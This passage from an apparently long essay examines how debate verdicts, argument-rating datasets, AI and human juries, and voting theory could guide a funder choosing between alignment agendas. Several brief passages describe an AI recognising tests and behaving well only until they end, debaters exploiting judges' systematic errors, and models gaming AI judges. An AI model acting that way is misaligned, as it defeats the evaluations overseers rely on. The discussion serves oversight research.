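Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read the text differently and still found each other's readings implausible. Another concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far this point had already been taken into account, since someone who proposes forced relocation may well know that it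 overrides people's choices.

The third position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth live with the same constraint, so it would be strange to call only the second person unfree to walk.

| Score | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
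|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All four raters agreed on what the critique attacked, but not on whether it worked, because that depends on whether the reader shares the intuition. Cooper and Oesterheld were 0.40 apart on the researchers' measure. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that raters' intuitions influenced their scores for arguments like this one, and that people's intuitions are often closely tied to their conclusions.

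### AI models as raters

If AI models can imitate the raters, a developer could score thousands of arguments cheaply. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two critiques of the same position Cooper had rated higher. Mistakes counted for more when her two scores were further apart, and random guessing gave an error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090.

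Letting models reason at length before answering barely helped. Claude Opus 4.1's error was 0.086 with reasoning on and 0.090 with it off, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with reasoning (0.112) than without it (0.098). Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers' best guess was that companies train reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

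Models have improved since then. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings, and its makers had combined it with two other tests into a single index (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of an estimated achievable maximum of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on the argument ratings in about a year.

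Reasoning may also help more than it used to. In a small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 with reasoning and 0.065 without. The proportional difference was smaller for Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model (0.100 with reasoning and 0.108 without).

The same researchers found that Qwen, before any extra training, overrated poor critiques more often when AI models had written them, which matters for debate because models write the arguments there. It gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the human expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally poor critiques by people. After training on the expert's scores, it gave none of them such a high score. It also kept most of its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just learned to recognise a writing style.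 But the researchers expect that a model rewarded for high scores from such a judge would find other ways to exploit it.

All these results measure closeness to the human raters, and Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, the current score for this part of the index is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. With 2,140 ratings in total, more than half of the critiques must have only one, so the "average" is usually Cooper's rating alone. A model that disagreed with Cooper for a good reason would therefore score lower. Other researchers already rely on the dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), for example, used it to check that training models to avoid risk had not damaged their conceptual reasoning.

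### Would rival camps agree as well?

Four of the six raters co-wrote the 2025 paper. They worked on the rubric together, so they had probably settled many questions about what makes a critique good before the test began. They also wrote some of the critiques, and report that their long ones were almost always strong. The rating system hid who had written each critique, but raters could often tell from the style.

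The three psychiatrists in the earlier study also shared a rubric and practised with it, yet only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the responses. By contrast, the argument dataset's creators estimate that an ideal rater's scores would have a correlation of about 0.85 with theirs. The two figures measure different things, and both tend to be higher when the material varies more in quality. Raters can agree more easily when a collection mixes very weak critiques with very strong ones. The arguments left at the end of a good debate would probably be harder to tell apart in quality.

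*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews 103 datasets of argument ratings and takes a less hopeful view. It assumes that judgments of argument quality are unavoidably subjective, so several different ratings can be valid, and it notes that raters generally agree only moderately. Forty-five of the datasets came with no information about the raters' backgrounds, and only five included the raters' stance on the issue. There is therefore little evidence on whether people on opposing sides rate arguments alike. Cooper and colleagues do at least keep each person's scores, including those from before the discussion, unlike the makers of most such datasets.

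The discussions may also have produced some conformity, despite the instructions, but one result suggests that conformity isn't the whole explanation. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI models' ratings while rechecking, though they seemed to help little, and the final average includes her own final scores. Careful rereading still seems to explain much of her movement toward the average. Nobody has a similar figure for the other raters. If two separate groups discussed the same critiques and ended up with similar scores, conformity within each group would be a less likely explanation.

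The raters found that differences of interpretation caused far more trouble than intuitions did. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced other results, and alignment researchers could well do so. Much of the dispute among alignment researchers concerns systems that don't exist yet, so they often argue from analogies, such as Soares's comparison with human evolution. Deciding whether such an analogy seems apt is close to the kind of judgment on which the four raters of the freedom critique disagreed.

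### The rubric applied to an alignment plan

The following example and its scores are invented. The position is that developers should plant faults in current models, find out which safety methods remove them, and rely on those methods for much more capable systems. The critique is that a much more capable system could recognise a test and behave well until the test ended, so success on current models is weak evidence. The raters are Judges A and B from the earlier worked example.

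| Score | Judge A (prosaic alignment) | Judge B (agent foundations) |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The judges agree on four of the seven scores, and both think the critique attacks a claim the plan needs. That is more informative than two opposing votes. But the judges are 0.37 apart on the researchers' measure, almost as far apart as Cooper and Oesterheld are on freedom.

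To score strength, each judge has to estimate how likely a capable system is to behave this way and how well developers could prevent it. The judges disagreed about the same question when they interpreted the two safety experiments. They can also disagree about how to apply the rule on priced-in points. Judge A can say that every prosaic researcher knows this objection and plans around it, while Judge B can answer that nothing in the text suggests such a plan.

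Another rule may favour one camp. A critique is normally weaker if an obvious small change would rescue the position it attacks, unless that position proposes a method or experiment. Under the rubric, a critique that exposes a loophole in an alignment technique should therefore score highly even if the loophole is easy to patch. This makes sense for finding flaws, but Judge A expects developers to patch flaws as they find them, and may think the rule exaggerates how much each flaw counts against an agenda.

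Adding context to the position would bring the scores together. If it began "if these systems can't tell a test from real use", both judges would give the critique a centrality near 0, because the plan would no longer claim anything about systems that can. But the funder would still have to decide whether the systems can tell the difference. Similarly, Shah and Soares agreed about what a sharp left turn would mean for Shah's plan, but favoured different research because they disagreed about whether one would happen.

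### From scores to a choice of agenda

A funder needs the second thesis, that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions, to be true, but there is less evidence for it. Cooper and colleagues support it by observing that people typically use arguments to reach conclusions on philosophical issues. The rating test didn't measure whether scoring arguments brought people's conclusions closer together or made those conclusions more accurate.

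Judges could give every argument the same score and still choose different research plans. Suppose that Judge A starts with an 80% probability that an empirical plan will help and a 20% probability that a theoretical one will, and Judge B starts with the reverse. Both accept that the best critique of each plan refutes half of the case for the empirical one and 30% of the case for the theoretical one. If each judge lowers their probabilities in proportion, Judge A ends with 40% for the empirical plan and 14% for the theoretical one, and Judge B ends with 10% and 56%, so each still prefers the plan they favored at the start.

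The scores also apply to a particular text, not to the agenda behind it. A critique that refutes a badly written case for studying embedded agency would score close to 1, even if it had no force against a better case. A developer who chose the texts, or trained one side's debaters less well, could make an agenda look weak without any rater making a mistake.

A judge also can't simply add up the scores. Ten critiques that each refute 20% of the case for an agenda together refute about 89% of it if they are independent, but only 20% if they are the same objection in different words. Someone has to decide how much the critiques overlap, as with the ten papers that shared one assumption.

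## Choosing the judges: one expert, a mixed jury or separate verdicts

However a developer breaks up the question, somebody has to give the verdicts used to train the debaters. The developer could rely on one trusted expert, pool the votes of a mixed jury, or keep each camp's verdicts separate.

### One trusted expert

The main advantage of a single expert is consistency. If that person accepts an argument in one debate and rejects it in the next, the debaters can point out the contradiction. A group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent, as some examples below show.

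A good expert may also be more accurate than a group. If judges are independent and each right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 17 of them to match one judge who is right 80% of the time. But nobody has a track record of choosing correctly between alignment agendas. The developer would have to pick the expert by reputation, and researchers are often most respected within their own camp.

The expert then judges every debate by the views of their own camp. If Judge A from the worked example is wrong about what experiments on current models show, A will make the same mistake in every debate, so running more debates won't expose it.

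An AI judge has the same problem and may be less consistent than it seems. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the two answers that AI judges were comparing. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. They also warn that replacing a judge can change the scores given to the same answers, and that accuracy figures alone don't show why. A developer who upgrades the judge during training could therefore change the standard unintentionally.

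### The arithmetic of juries

The usual argument for a jury goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least four of them are, which has a probability of

∑ C(7, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.71, for *k* from 4 to 7,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of seven. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a jury of seven does worse than any of its members, at 29%.

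If the seven judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, like a single judge. Yang and colleagues use a formula that also covers partly correlated errors. It predicts that the majority is right 64% of the time if the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.2, and 61% if it is 0.5, so even moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of using several judges.

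The best reason to mix the jury is that judges from one camp are likely to make correlated mistakes, because they read the evidence in the same way. But a mixed jury only helps if the debate influences how its members vote, since if they all vote with their camps, the result depends only on which camp has more seats.

Choosing jurors at random doesn't solve this. Suppose 80% of the available experts work in prosaic alignment, the rest work in agent foundations, and everyone votes with their camp. With one random judge per debate, agent foundations wins 20% of the time. With seven, it wins only about 3% of the time, because it rarely gets four seats. A larger jury can therefore reduce a minority camp's influence. The developer could reserve seats for each camp and let the camps nominate their own judges, but would still have to decide which groups count as camps and how many seats each gets.

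A unanimous jury isn't always reassuring either. In the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that the logic of this rule applies to any group of judges that somebody could capture.

A shared premise could have a similar effect on an agenda debate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all seven judges share a premise that makes them vote for the empirical agenda whatever the debaters say. Otherwise, they judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. If the funder starts with even odds, a 7–0 vote for the empirical agenda raises the probability that it is better to only 55%. A 5–2 vote raises it to 77%, because the two dissenters show that the judges don't all share the premise.

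### What panels did in experiments

Carro and colleagues tested juries as well as single judges. They formed the human juries after the experiments by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting each group's votes, so the members never met as a group.

When the researchers gave more weight to confident voters, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method, but it produced only two more right answers than equal voting (47 compared with 45), the same lead as before the debate. This is little evidence that weighting by confidence helps.

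The group's makeup mattered much more. Weighted voting after the debate was right 86% of the time when most members began with the true general belief. When most began with the false one, it was right 44% of the time, up from 19% before the debate. Debate helped both kinds of group, but a funder who could choose the members would still have had a large influence on the verdict.

Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss the debate. In the AI panels, they told each judge which general belief to hold and gave one side a majority of one. The majority held the false belief in half of the panels, so accuracy near 50% was expected.

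| Panel | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People in small groups | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges who had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges who could disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges using various models who could disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Discussion made people more confident (from 66 to 71 out of 100) but not more accurate. Among the AI panels in the table, only the fall in accuracy under forced agreement and the rise in the diverse panels were statistically significant. The fall came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief, where accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%.

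The AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three Claude judges, a judge who was outvoted after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time when disagreement was allowed and 54% of the time when it wasn't. Being right did little to prevent this. In panels of seven Claude judges, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels of seven, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong adopted it 27.8% of the time.

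It is unclear why diversity helped, because the diverse panels both used several models and gave each judge a demographic persona. These panels were more accurate even before the debate, and their judges followed an assigned false belief less closely. The benefit may therefore have come from including models that were easier to correct. The researchers didn't test voting in diverse panels. Increasing panels from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve final accuracy.

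Yang and colleagues found that adding AI judges can improve accuracy very little because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. They asked each model for several votes on each question. On a benchmark designed to mislead AI judges, the correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

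AI jurors can also disagree often without anyone knowing which is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury judged 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers had no expert verdicts to compare these with, so they didn't use the jury for their main findings. A developer would also lack expert verdicts to check a jury's decisions on the funder's question.

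Some methods protect a jury from faulty members. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on AI juries, shows that a single corrupted judge can distort an ordinary pooled score by any amount, and proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. This protection makes sense when an AI judge has broken down or refuses to answer. But a method that discounts unusual scores could also discount the only agent foundations researcher on a panel of mostly prosaic alignment researchers, because the scores alone don't show whether a judge is faulty or sincerely disagrees.

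### Mistakes that a whole jury shares

Debaters trained to win will look for mistakes that judges make reliably. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A jury whose members share the same biases would offer much less protection. The panel experiments fit this argument but test it only mildly, because the debaters had to defend assigned statements and couldn't search for the claims a jury was most likely to misjudge.

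Another approach changes the debate so that its result doesn't depend on a few bad judgments. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that a judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob that it is false. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such set of errors.

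The AI researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stopped making progress, then lower it a little, though Irving admitted this "isn't amazing".

A bigger difficulty for agenda debates is deciding which questions count towards the total. Questions about whether results on current models apply to stronger ones are a tiny fraction of everything a judge might consider. If ε is a fraction of everything a judge might consider, Bob can overwrite every answer about stronger models, and Alice can never win a case for an empirical agenda. If ε is a fraction of only the questions that come up in agenda debates, Bob can't overwrite them all, but the method doesn't protect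 against a judge who gets all of them wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute wants researchers to study how to pool ratings, weight them by confidence and improve them through discussion. But its list of research priorities, *Cognitive Science*, assumes that an AI's output has a quality that people could know in theory. Jurors may also disagree because they want different things. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. A larger jury can average out some biases, but if one juror cares most about quick feedback and another about coverage of superhuman systems, averaging their preferences doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

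### What voting cannot settle

Suppose three judges rank three agendas.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Oversight |
| Judge 2 | Interpretability | Oversight | Agent foundations |
| Judge 3 | Oversight | Agent foundations | Interpretability |

The three-judge panel prefers agent foundations to interpretability, interpretability to oversight, and oversight to agent foundations, each by two votes to one. Each judge ranks the three agendas in a clear order, but the panel's preferences go in a circle. If every ranking is equally likely, this happens in one of every 18 three-judge panels.

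Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. If the funder holds a vote between two agendas and puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins. The cycle also affects training, since any answer a debater gives will lose to one of the others. If the debaters choose their answers at the same time, their best strategy is to pick each agenda a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

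A panel can also contradict itself about a single agenda. Suppose all three judges agree that the funder should choose agent foundations if and only if current methods will fail on much stronger systems and a mathematical theory could provide something better in time.

| | Current methods will fail | Theory could help in time | Fund agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
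| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is a problem for the methods in earlier sections that break a question into parts, because the verdict depends on whether a developer asks the panel about each premise or only about the conclusion.

Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose the conclusion holds only if two premises are both true, and each of three judges is independently right about each premise 70% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If only one is true, voting on the premises is right 83% of the time and voting on the conclusion 89%. Voting on the premises therefore misses fewer good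 agendas but approves more bad ones, and the developer has to decide which mistake is worse.

A better voting rule can't remove all of these problems. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, mentioned earlier, covers methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Two conditions on such methods seem reasonable. If every judge prefers one agenda to another, the overall ranking should place the preferred one higher. And the order of any two agendas should depend only on how the judges rank those two. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one judge's preferences always prevail. A developer who insists on Arrow's conditions must therefore rely on a single expert.

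*Theory choice and social choice* (Okasha, 2011) treats the criteria for a good theory as voters. Accuracy gives one ranking of the theories and simplicity another, and the scientist has to combine them. Kuhn allowed several reasonable ways of doing this, but if Arrow's conditions apply, there may be none. A dictatorship would mean that one criterion, such as accuracy, always overruled the others.

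Okasha also considers a way out proposed by the economist Amartya Sen, which is to use more information than rankings. The weighted totals in the worked example do this, because their weights fix how many points of coverage equal one point of feedback. The totals avoid Arrow's result, but somebody has to choose the weights, and A and B disagree about them.

The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to some important choices between theories, including the one between Copernicus and Ptolemy. The theorem assumes that voters could rank the options in any order, but Kuhn's criteria can rank rival theories in only a few ways. Okasha later replied to Morreau and another critic, Jacob Stegenga. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) describes the continuing debate over whether theory choice fits Arrow's model.

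Morreau's objection is less helpful for a jury of people. There may be only one way to rank two theories by simplicity, but three researchers could easily rank three agendas in any order. Restricting the debate to two agendas avoids the cycle and Arrow's theorem, but whoever picks the two rejects the others before the debate starts.

### Separate verdicts for each camp

A developer could instead have a panel from each camp judge the debate, and report both results. The funder might then learn that 80% of prosaic alignment judges favoured an empirical agenda after the debate, compared with 10% of agent foundations judges. A single verdict would hide this difference, which the funder might want to investigate.

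*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early tool for working with such differences. Its model learned from many people's ratings of online comments and predicted how each person would rate a new one. Users could then specify a jury, such as one with more members of the groups that online abuse often targets, and see its predicted verdict. In a field evaluation, users chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications.

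Applying this to agendas would be harder. The surveys of alignment researchers covered earlier were small, and none collected verdicts on many debates. Describing a person to a general-purpose model may not make up for this lack of data, since Rahman and colleagues found that doing so didn't improve GPT-4o's predictions of that person's verdicts. A model trained on a camp's past verdicts might also fail to predict how its members would respond to a new argument. That would defeat much of the purpose of debate, which is to find arguments that change people's minds.

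Separate verdicts also complicate training, because each debater needs a single reward. A developer could train one pair of debaters for each camp's judges, but each pair might learn to say what its camp wants to hear. A more useful model would give the condition on which the verdicts depend, such as "fund this agenda if you expect results on current models to carry over". A funder would then see both answers and why they differ, instead of only the answer that suits their own views.

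Publishing separate verdicts still means deciding whose to include. Giving every camp equal space could make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one, but leaving out small camps could hide a good objection. Reporting the size of each panel and how its members were chosen would help, but the developer would still choose which camps to include. The funder would then have to decide between their verdicts.

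### Tests that both camps accept in advance

The debaters could also look for an experiment that would change both judges' minds. Before anyone runs it, each judge would estimate how likely each result is if the disputed claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false.

Suppose judge A gives an 80% chance to the claim that current methods will carry over to much stronger models, and judge B gives it 20%. Both agree that a test would succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A success would raise A to 97% and B to 69%, while a failure would lower A to 31% and B to 3%. Either result would put both judges on the same side of 50%. They also make different predictions about the test, with A giving success a 74% chance and B 26%.

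This is a demanding standard. If the test succeeded 70% of the time when the claim was true and 30% of the time when it was false, a success would raise judge B's confidence in the claim only to 37%, and a failure would lower judge A's only to 63%. Either result would shift both judges' estimates without changing either verdict.

A developer could reward debaters for proposing tests that meet the higher standard. This would encourage them to find out what each camp counts as evidence, which ordinary debates give them less reason to do. But both judges could accept a badly designed test, so the opposing debater should also have a chance to attack it.

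Some disputes may have no suitable test yet. Soares, for instance, couldn't say in advance what level of AI ability, reached without a sharp left turn, would change his mind. Both camps might accept only an experiment on a much stronger system, and the funder would have decided long before it could be run. A successful test also wouldn't settle any disagreement about values.

### Dividing the effort

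A funder with enough money can support more than one agenda. Like Kuhn, the philosopher Philip Kitcher saw a benefit in scientists making different choices. He argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that science as a whole may suffer if every scientist sensibly chooses the same approach. He suggested that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit has a reason to join a less crowded project.

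For example, suppose a funder has ten research teams, and everyone agrees that an empirical agenda has a 60% chance of being workable and a theoretical one has an independent 50% chance. If an agenda is workable, *n* teams have a 1 − 0.7ⁿ chance of succeeding, so each extra team adds less than the one before. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 58% if all ten teams work on the empirical agenda, and 71% if six work on it and four work on the theoretical one.

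Dividing the teams can also help when the judges disagree. Suppose judge A thinks the empirical agenda has an 80% chance of being workable and the theoretical one 20%, while judge B thinks the reverse. The table shows each judge's estimate of the chance that at least one agenda will succeed.

| Empirical teams | Theoretical teams | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 78% | 39% |
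| 5 | 5 | 72% | 72% |
| 1 | 9 | 39% | 78% |

Judge A's favourite division is nine teams to one, and judge B's is one to nine. An even split is only six points worse for each judge than their favourite, while the other judge's favourite is 39 points worse. They can therefore agree on a reasonable compromise without agreeing on which agenda is better.

The compromise depends on each extra team adding less than the one before. If an agenda needed at least six teams to achieve anything, an even split would waste all ten, and the funder would have to choose one agenda. Debaters could argue about this using past projects, which provide some evidence of how much progress small groups can make. An even split also helps less if the agendas are likely to fail for the same reason, as two kinds of experiment might if both assume that future systems will resemble current ones.

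An even split isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the funder groups the agendas. If the funder splits the money equally among oversight, interpretability, model organisms and agent foundations, agent foundations gets 25%. If the funder treats the first three as branches of prosaic alignment and splits the money equally between prosaic alignment and agent foundations, agent foundations gets 50%.
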